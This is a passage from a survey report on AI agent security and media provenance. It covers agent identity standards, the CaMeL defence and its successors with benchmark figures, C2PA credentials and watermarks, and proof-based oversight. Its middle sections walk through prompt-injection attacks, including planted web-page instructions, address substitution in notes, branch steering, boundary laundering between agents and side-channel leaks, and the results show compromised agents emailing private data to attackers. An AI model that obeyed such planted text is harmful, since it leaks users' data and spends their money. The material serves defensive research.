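Raskar and colleagues draw a lesson from broadband, which replaced dial-up because telephone networks could not support what people wanted to do online. But DSL, one of the main kinds of broadband, ran over the same copper telephone wires, so the example fits their phased hybrid at least as well as a complete switch. Companies could keep using domain names and certificates for services they already know, and Nina's agent could book her whole trip this way. They could try an index where agents need to find unfamiliar services by function.

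### How the designs fare against NIST's advice

NIST, the US standards agency, has been collecting advice on agent identity since February 2026, when it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how existing standards might need to change. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In August, Fisher drew on public comments to describe five common practices that weaken security: giving agents a person's login details, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too much on human approval. Booth (2026) then set out principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

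Hardt's AAuth and AIMS both do well on the first two. Both give the agent its own credentials, so Nina doesn't have to share her password, and both avoid static keys. Ordinary OAuth can also do much of this if a company sets it up carefully. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers.

Neither design guarantees narrow access. The airline decides which permissions it offers, and if "manage bookings" is the narrowest, even a perfectly identified agent gets too much access. A mission could express the limit Nina wants, but the person server can apply it only to requests it receives.

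The designs could improve human approval or make it worse. Fisher warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. Under AAuth, Nina might get four requests before any question about the fare, one to approve the mission and one for the agent's first contact with each of the three companies. On her next trip with the same companies, she might need to approve only the mission. AIMS could spare her most of these requests if the companies already trust her employer's identity provider, but the employer's administrators would then have to set sensible limits in advance.

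The hardest case for both AAuth and AIMS is an agent that runs locally under the user's own account. If Nina runs an agent on her laptop and lets it use a browser where she is already logged in, the airline sees only Nina. The agent can do everything she can do there without a new protocol, registration or the airline's cooperation. For many people, this is the real alternative to AAuth or AIMS. Fisher concludes that for consumers, the secure option must also be the easy one. An airline could encourage people to use identified agents by giving those agents a faster way to book than its website. This would benefit the airline and the agents' users even if no other airline did the same.

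NIST's advice favours existing standards for companies' internal use. Fisher recommends SPIFFE and OAuth, and describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that adds to them. This supports Lombardo's claim only weakly, because NIST's project set out to show how such standards could be applied. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least for now. It therefore doesn't cover the hotel that has never heard of Nina's employer, which is the case where Hardt's argument for a new protocol is strongest.

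None of these designs prevents prompt injection. If text on a hotel's web page leads Nina's agent to book the most expensive suite within her budget, the hotel receives a correctly signed request, and neither the signature nor the token shows that the hotel's text prompted the booking.

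## CaMeL: capabilities wrapped around existing models

A hotel can exploit Nina's permissions by planting an instruction on its web page, without having her password or her agent's key, because the agent already has those permissions and reads the page as part of its work. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as a single stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey, so the agent can become a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did.

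Most defences either filter the text before the agent reads it or train the model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested both kinds. With the model Qwen3-max, a filter called PromptArmor let 0.8% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's emails, files and web pages. It let 60.3% succeed on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an instruction over several records and refine it beforehand. With Llama 3.3, a training method called SecAlign let 1.5% succeed on AgentDojo and 45.6% on AgentLAB. Both AgentLAB rates were still lower than with no defence.

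Newer models resist more attacks on their own. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo. They warn against treating this as immunity, because attacks succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

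*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Its system, CaMeL, surrounds the model with ordinary software that limits what a fooled model can do. The design comes from long-established security principles and doesn't require retraining the model. The developer of a single agent can adopt it without waiting for anyone else.

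### One request, step by step

Suppose Nina asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model chooses which tools to use, but reads only Nina's request and the tool descriptions. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools.

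The privileged model writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simplified plan looks like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("the document Bob requested", notes)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, then runs the plan:

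1. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people who may read them.
2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a file name. The interpreter tags both as coming from the notes and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
3. It fetches the document and tags it with the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the policy for the email tool. The policy might allow the email only if Nina typed the address herself or the recipient may already read the document. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Nina.

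CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" refers to these tags. Each tag describes a piece of data, whereas a capability in seL4 grants the right to use a resource.

Now suppose Eve can edit the notes. If she adds an instruction to forward all of Nina's files, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only return text, and the plan contains no step that forwards files. If she replaces Bob's address with her own, the last step of the plan will try to email the document to her. Willison's original design would have sent it, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL blocks the email because the address is tagged as coming from the notes and Eve is not among the document's readers.

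Eve can still do some harm without violating the policy. If Bob may read two versions of a budget, she can change the file name in the notes so that he gets the wrong one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a costlier case, in which a user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's stated goals exclude preventing such attacks. A policy could forbid all payments based on files, but that would also block genuine ones.

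### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The first version of the CaMeL paper, in March 2025, reported that CaMeL solved 67% of them. The revised version, in June, reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Garby and colleagues note that two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. One was the false payment request. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews containing text that the benchmark treats as evidence of a successful attack.

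CaMeL also uses more tokens, the word fragments that AI companies usually charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

In 2026 other researchers found CaMeL almost as hard to attack on AgentDojo, but much worse at ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues tested it with two large models, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open-weight models.

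| Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | None |
| 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |

Small models often can't write a working plan. In 68% of attempts, one of them failed to produce a program that would run. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, partly because it repeatedly tried to repair faulty programs.

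The policies may reduce success even more than poor planning does. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 solved 66.7% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. They ran only 16 tasks, three times each, so both figures could be wrong by more than 20 points. But a second model also did much worse with the policies on.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents on industrial maintenance tasks with CaMeL's policies turned off. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models will probably continue to reduce the loss caused by planning, but they can't complete a task that a policy forbids.

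Results on AgentDojo also overstate CaMeL's security. When Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with Qwen3-max on other benchmarks, 12.3% of attacks through malicious tool descriptions succeeded, as did 35.2% of the attacks in AgentLAB. CaMeL's privileged model reads tool descriptions as trusted text, which probably explains the first figure. An agent that connects to unfamiliar MCP servers would therefore need a separate way to check their tool descriptions.

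### The costs of deployment

Someone has to write a policy for each tool. AgentDojo's four sets of tasks needed 28 policies, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), of the security company SentinelAI, warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that such a company could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Tool owners must also describe the exact format of each tool's output, because the privileged model must write code to handle that output without seeing it.

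Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that its security wouldn't depend on code or rules written by the agent's own model. It doesn't need a separately written policy for each tool because it uses the tool's existing description to identify sensitive inputs, such as recipients and amounts, and restricts them to values the user typed. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. CapLite solved 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, with less than a fifth of the tokens. However, it would have to ask Nina to confirm Bob's address, since she didn't type it.

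CaMeL, too, asks for approval whenever a policy doesn't clearly allow an action. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the problem Fisher described, that users approve requests without reading them. Nina could approve Eve's address this way. A company can reduce the number of requests with more detailed policies, but writing them takes more work.

Some tasks don't suit CaMeL because the agent can't plan them before it reads the data. A coding agent, for example, may have to read an error message before it can select the next file to open. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this problem caused most failures on ordinary tasks. The privileged model can include branches in the plan for situations it foresees, but an attacker may then be able to choose the branch by altering the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through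 its screen, calls this branch steering.

In an extreme case, branches can undo the separation between instructions and data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose which tools the agent used and allowed two attacks to succeed.

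Li and colleagues' own system, ToolFence, lets the agent plan as it goes. A separate program checks each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request, and an isolated model can grant missing permissions. ToolFence solved 64.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with Qwen3-max, and no attacks succeeded. In a test of 200 cases, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took almost 13 times as long. But attackers can sometimes get the isolated model to permit a malicious step by making it look necessary. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than against CaMeL.

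The tags can also miss information that leaks through a side channel, an indirect signal such as the number or timing of an agent's actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a plan that reads a secret number and requests a harmless web page that many times. Anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests.

Garby and colleagues found another leak in how CaMeL handles branches. A plan might set a variable to "rich" and change it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as private. A later line can then email the variable, revealing that the balance is high. Eve can't add such lines herself, because the privileged model never reads her text, but the model might write them by accident. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows more generally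 that tags that follow data but ignore branches are not enough for every plan.

Garby and colleagues rule out this kind of leak in their own system with a machine-checked proof, as seL4's developers ruled out many errors in their kernel. Their agent solved 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The agent's plans can mark certain data as trusted in advance, which allows it to pay a bill described in a file. Both successful attacks used a false payment request in such a file.

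### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL writes its plan as a program before the agent reads any data, so other software can inspect the plan first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a set of states and possible steps, then uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the plan. This avoids running a long task that CaMeL would have blocked at the last step.

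CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, whereas CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about sequences of calls. For example, a security team's agent might have to get human approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote to break such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the comparison shows a difference in scope, not quality.

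The agent still needs CaMeL's checks while it works. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies, but others depend on facts that may change, such as who can open a shared file. The model checker also treats every loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject some safe plans. A plan can also follow every rule without doing what the user wanted, which happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

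### When agents pass work to one another

CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even if every agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator instructed two other agents, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

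The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator's plan included a summary of that text in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any such group of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include results in their instructions.

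Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and tagged data, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL's success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate CaMeL agents.

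All the agents in each test had the same protection, so it is less clear what happens when only some have it. Suppose Nina's agent uses multi-CaMeL and the hotel's agent doesn't. Nina's agent can label part of its message as data, but the hotel's agent will give the whole message to a single model, which may obey an instruction hidden in the data. Nina's agent can still treat the hotel's reply as untrusted data, so its own plan remains safe.

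Protection is harder when an unprotected agent gives instructions to a protected one. Its messages have no tags, so the protected agent can't tell which words came from a user and which from a web page. It must either obey the message and risk boundary laundering, where untrusted text is treated as a user's instruction, or treat the whole message as data and refuse the work. Even if the message has tags, the receiving agent has to trust whoever attached them, which is difficult between companies.

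Protecting only some agents can still help. In one known attack, text in a public database leads a database agent to open a private one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried this attack five times on a group of agents that all used CaMeL, and it failed each time because the database agent's plan had no step that opened the private database. Protecting that agent alone should be enough against this attack. CaMeL therefore benefits the first adopter, while multi-CaMeL has a network effect because both sides of a conversation need it.

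### What products use

Some widely used agents have safeguards that leave them freer to plan as they go. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before running many commands, and in October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that limits which files and websites those commands can reach. OpenAI's Codex also runs commands in a sandbox. A sandbox suits coding because the agent can explore freely within it. But if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message, as Tallam and Miller point out.

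Google has adopted part of CaMeL's approach in Chrome. In December 2025 it described a second model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Google named the two-model pattern and CaMeL as inspirations. It combined the second model with a filter for injected instructions, limits on which websites the agent may use, and requests for user approval before sensitive steps such as payments.

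Amazon's Bedrock guardrails apply the related idea of checking a model's work with formal logic. Nikolaou and colleagues cite them as probably the best-known industrial example, and report that Amazon has recently added support for rules about the order of events.

The commercial case for full CaMeL depends on how often an agent gets new kinds of requests. As with capability operating systems, customers can't easily see the security benefit, but they immediately notice when an agent can't finish a task. The maker of a general assistant therefore risks losing customers to a less secure competitor. The risk is smaller for a company whose agent only files expenses or pays invoices, because most requests follow a few patterns. The company can write the policies once and reuse plans it has already checked.

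## Content Credentials and watermarks for AI-made media

CaMeL's tags record where data came from, but only inside one agent. Pictures and videos pass between cameras, editing programs and websites from different companies, so a record of their origin has to travel with them. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Viewers see the records under the name Content Credentials. Some companies also use watermarks, which hide a signal in the picture itself.

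### One photograph's journey

Suppose Mara, a newspaper photographer, takes a picture of a flooded bridge. If every program along the way supports C2PA, this happens:

1. Her camera creates a manifest, a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. The manifest includes a hash, a short number calculated from the image file that changes if even one pixel does. The camera signs the manifest and attaches a certificate for its key.
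2. Mara crops and brightens the picture. When she exports it, the editing program creates a second manifest, which lists her changes and contains a hash of the new file. The program keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history and signs the new one with a different key.
3. The newspaper posts the picture on a social platform, which checks the manifest. The platform also makes smaller copies of the picture. These don't match the hash, so the platform has to add and sign a manifest of its own.
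4. A reader clicks a small "cr" symbol on the picture and sees which camera took it and how Mara edited it.

An image generator starts the same kind of history, except that its manifest states that AI made the picture.

C2PA (2025) distinguishes "valid" credentials from "trusted" ones. A credential is valid if nobody has tampered with it, and trusted if its signer is also on a recognised list, much like a browser's list of certificate authorities. The list matters because anyone can create a key and sign a statement that a generated picture came from a camera.

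Even a trusted credential doesn't show that a picture is truthful. Mara's camera would sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a fake on a high-quality screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the hash may leave out parts of the file, which someone could change without detection. It argues that checking software should detect any change, including changes to metadata outside the manifest.

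The history also disappears if any program along the way deletes it. If the platform removes the manifest, the reader can't tell the picture from one that never had credentials, even though Mara's camera and editing program both added to it. Users can also delete a manifest by accident. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora generator kept its credentials when downloaded with the download button, but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". Taking a screenshot also loses the credentials.

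### Watermarks and their detectors

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In a simplified version, an image has a million pixels, and a secret key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each. The generator makes each +1 pixel brighter and each −1 pixel darker by one step out of 256, which nobody would notice. The detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by that pixel's +1 or −1, then adds up the results.

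In an unmarked image, the results mostly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total is usually about 50,000 above or below zero. The watermark adds one per pixel, or 1,000,000 in all, which is 20 times as much. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size reduces the watermark's contribution to 250,000 and the typical chance total to 25,000. The watermark still stands out clearly if the detector can identify which part of the picture remains.

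Google's SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it too needs a matching detector, so software that recognises one company's watermark won't necessarily find another's. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that Google's Gemini chatbot recognised images from Google's generator in all five tests, even after the testers had removed the visible marks. Gemini did much worse with Sora videos. Wider use of SynthID would reduce this problem. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

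Outsiders have difficulty judging how robust these systems are. *AI Watermarking* (2026) points out that Google and Meta have published papers and code, but that it is unclear how closely these match the systems the companies use. Secrecy has some benefit, because an attacker with unlimited access to a detector can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the watermark.

Checking software can also use a watermark to recover a lost manifest. The watermark contains an identifying number, and a registry stores a copy of the manifest under that number. If a platform deletes Mara's manifest, the software can read the number from the pixels and get the copy from the registry. The picture may no longer match the hash, so the software also has to compare it with the registered original. Otherwise, someone could copy Mara's watermark onto a fake, and the software would show Mara's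 history for it.

The registry can instead use a perceptual fingerprint, a summary of a picture's appearance that changes little when someone resizes the picture. This works without a watermark but produces some false matches. The website imgkey puts the false-match rate for widely used methods at around one in a million. If that is the rate for each comparison, a search of 100 million pictures would return about 100 false matches.

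### Detectors that need no cooperation

Forensic detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in their output. They are the only tools in this section that can work on a fake whose maker added no mark. However, new generators leave different traces, and ordinary compression can hide them.

False alarms are also a serious problem when most pictures are real. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. Among a million pictures of which 1% are fake, it would flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine pictures, so only about one in six flagged pictures would be fake. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that watermark designers can make false alarms much rarer because they control both the signal and the detector.

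General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for either kind of detector. In NewsGuard's test, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the fake videos made with Sora, although OpenAI develops both.

### What a missing credential shows

Most pictures have no credentials, so viewers need to know how suspicious that should make them. Let p be the share of genuine photographs that carry credentials, and suppose fakes never carry any. All fakes then lack credentials, as do a share 1 − p of genuine photographs. By Bayes' rule, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

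1 / (1 − p)

Suppose an editor thought beforehand that a picture had a 10% chance of being fake, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| Genuine photographs with credentials | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a fake after finding no credential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 20 | 69% |

At 5% adoption, a missing credential provides almost no evidence. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* makes a similar, qualitative argument that people would be deterred from removing metadata only if viewers treated its absence as suspicious, which requires credentials on all content, whether genuine or not.

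The formula assumes that credentials survive until someone checks them. If 95% of genuine photographs start with credentials but platforms remove the credentials from half of those, 47.5% still have them, and the multiplier drops from 20 to 1.9.

It also assumes that the picture is as likely to have credentials as any other genuine photograph. If 95% of genuine photographs have them, but only 20% of those from a war zone where people use old phones, the multiplier for a picture from there is 1.25 rather than 20. A viewer who used 20 would wrongly dismiss a lot of real evidence.

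Some fakes do carry credentials, usually ones that identify them as AI-made. If a share q of fakes has them, the multiplier becomes (1 − q)/(1 − p). With p at 95% and q at 50%, it is 10.

A credential that is present can be useful at any level of adoption. A newspaper that gives its photographers signing cameras can check their pictures as soon as they arrive, whatever other newspapers or platforms do. C2PA is therefore incrementally deployable for this purpose, but not for helping members of the public judge pictures from strangers.

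### Adoption and independent tests

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, starting in May 2026 with two of its cameras. The system issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history.

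Phones matter more because people take most of their photographs with them. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs every photograph from its camera app by default. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials only to pictures its owner has edited with AI. Few of the world's phones are Pixels, so probably fewer than 5% of genuine photographs have credentials so far.

Several of the largest generators mark their output. OpenAI and Google's Gemini attach C2PA manifests, while Meta AI uses a simpler metadata label from IPTC, a standards body for the news media. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, and TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining too, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

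Platforms are the main point of failure for Content Credentials. In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the video's description, where few would look.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In a March 2026 follow-up, LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest rate, 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105, or 14%.

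This is partly because platforms read some companies' marks but not others'. IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA manifests but missed Google's, although both companies use the same standard. These studies measured labels on AI-made content, not how often a genuine photograph's credentials reach the viewer, though a platform that deletes all metadata will delete those too.

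### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could defeat the system. A user could combine pictures from several cameras, including one without C2PA, and the Z6 III would wrongly sign the result, so no stolen key was needed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that such a picture passed authentication checks.

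Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* says that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. If a thief steals a key on a known date, trusted timestamps can show which pictures predate the theft and are still reliable. They couldn't help Nikon's customers, because the fault had been there since the first day.

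PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that revoking any camera maker's certificate protects viewers only if the software that checks a picture also looks up whether the certificate is still good. Google could block eMudhra's exposed keys for Chrome users by updating a list in the browser. But photographs may stay in archives for decades, and many programs check them, none of which belong to Nikon.

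### Privacy

Giving each camera its own certificate limits the damage from a stolen key, but also lets people link pictures taken with the same camera. Suppose someone posts holiday photographs under their own name and a video of police violence anonymously. If the same certificate signed both, anyone can tell they came from the same phone. A manifest may also contain a name, a time or a location.

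The designers have partly answered this objection. Most of these details are optional, and C2PA's guidance lets editing software delete a statement from the history, as long as the new manifest records the deletion. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key for each photograph, so that nobody can link two pictures by their certificates.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) protected personal information in provenance data, except for anything inside a digital signature, which may well identify the signer. The state dropped the definition containing that exception in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the public tools for checking AI-made content now generally can't reveal personal information found in a picture unless the person expressly agrees.

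A harder objection to answer is that the more people distrust pictures without credentials, the less they will believe a witness who removes the credentials to stay anonymous. A newspaper could check the original privately and publish a copy under its own signature, without the witness's details, but this only helps witnesses who can reach a newspaper and trust it.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California now require much of what companies used to do voluntarily:

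| Start date | Where | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Makers of new generators mark their output, and organisations that publish deepfakes label them |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Makers of generators with over a million monthly users put hidden disclosures in pictures, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The same duties apply to generators of any size |
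| 2 December 2026 | EU | Makers of generators released before August must also mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms detect, show and keep provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | EU code of practice | Signatories make their watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and recorders add provenance data by default |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI-made media to carry machine-readable markings that are as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Organisations must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A July 2026 amendment set separate dates for older and newer systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

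The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can comply. It concludes that in most cases no single technique is good enough, so signatories use at least two, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. IPTC (2026) observes that C2PA is the only technology that currently fits the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it.

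Signatories must also offer detectors, which are free in most cases. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector separately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes several ways signatories can solve this, including a shared detector or a readable signpost in the picture that shows which detector to use.

California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden disclosures that name the provider and the system, give the date and time, and include a unique identifier. They must be permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. A provider no longer has to offer users a visible label. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day in violation counts separately.

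California goes further than Article 50 by placing duties on platforms as well as on those who make or use generators. The latest text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), will require social media, file-sharing and search services with more than two million monthly users to show whether a picture came from AI or a camera, and to let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly remove provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard if keeping it is technically feasible. The rule also covers messaging services that let people send content to more than 100 users at once.

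### Whether mandates can replace voluntary adoption

Mandates suit large generators and platforms because there are few of them and regulators can find them. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories of the EU code on 18 November, including 103 that signed the section on making and marking AI content. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which both make popular image generators, were not on the list. The law still applies to them, and they have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

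California's platform rule could have the largest effect on adoption. Camera makers gain little from signing pictures if platforms delete the signatures, and platforms gain little from displaying signatures if few pictures have them. DNSSEC had the same two-sided problem. From January, the rule requires large platforms to act without waiting for camera makers. If half of genuine photographs had credentials and platforms went from deleting half of those credentials to keeping them all, the multiplier for a missing credential would rise from 1.3 to 2.

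Requiring AI content to be marked does much less to stop people who want to deceive. They can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot and try to damage the watermark, or they can run an open-weight generator on their own computer and delete the code that adds the marks. California will forbid websites from knowingly offering generators that don't add disclosures, but people will still have the copies they already downloaded.

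Averages can therefore be misleading. Suppose 90% of AI-made pictures carry a mark that survives, but only 10% of those made to deceive do. If a viewer finds no mark on a suspicious picture, the odds that it is a deliberate fake fall by only a tenth. A viewer who relied on the 90% figure would think the odds had fallen by nine-tenths and might trust a fake because it had no mark.

Laws on generators also can't provide proof that a photograph is genuine. Cameras and phones have to sign photographs for that, and California's rule for devices starts only in 2028. Manufacturers would probably include the feature in phones they sell elsewhere too. If all new phones had it from 2028 and people replaced a quarter of their phones each year, about 68% of phones would sign photographs after four years. Even if every credential reached the viewer, a missing one would then multiply the odds that a photograph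 is fake by only about 3. Users could also turn signing off, and some would have good reasons to. Until at least the early 2030s, newspapers that want proof of where a picture came from will mostly have to get it from photographers who choose to sign their work.

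## Oversight of AI systems: proof-based designs and added layers

Oversight deals with how an AI system behaves, while Content Credentials and watermarks deal with what it has already produced. The most ambitious proposals would let a powerful AI system act only after other software had proved the action safe. Most oversight in use today is more modest, with companies adding logs, monitoring programs, published safety plans and incident reports to systems they already run.

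### A proof for a vaccine refrigerator

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of clean-slate designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

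Suppose an AI system runs a refrigerator full of vaccines and tries to use as little electricity as possible. The three parts might look like this:

- **World model:** each minute, outside heat warms the refrigerator by between 0 and 0.5 °C. Running the compressor for that minute cools it by 0.6 °C.
- **Safety specification:** the temperature always stays between 2 °C and 8 °C.
- **Verifier:** it approves the AI's choice only if the temperature will stay within the limits for every amount of warming the model allows. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over for a minute. The backup runs the compressor at 5 °C or above and turns it off below that.

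At 7.4 °C the AI may leave the compressor off, because the temperature can't rise above 7.9 °C in the next minute. At 7.7 °C it could reach 8.2 °C, so the verifier rejects that choice and the backup runs the compressor.

The proof has to show that the backup is safe wherever it takes over. If the temperature starts between 5 °C and 8 °C, it is between 4.4 °C and 7.9 °C a minute later. If it starts between 2 °C and 5 °C, it is between 2 °C and 5.5 °C a minute later. Both resulting ranges are within the limits, so a refrigerator that starts at a safe temperature stays at one.

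This argument doesn't depend on how the AI makes its choices, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow any kind of AI system at the centre of the design. A company could therefore put a verifier around a model it already has, as it can with CaMeL. It is harder to ensure that the AI can act only through the verifier.

The guarantee holds only while the world model is right. If someone leaves the door open and the refrigerator warms by 2 °C a minute, the compressor can't keep up and the proof no longer applies. A monitor could still detect the unexpected warming and alert a technician.

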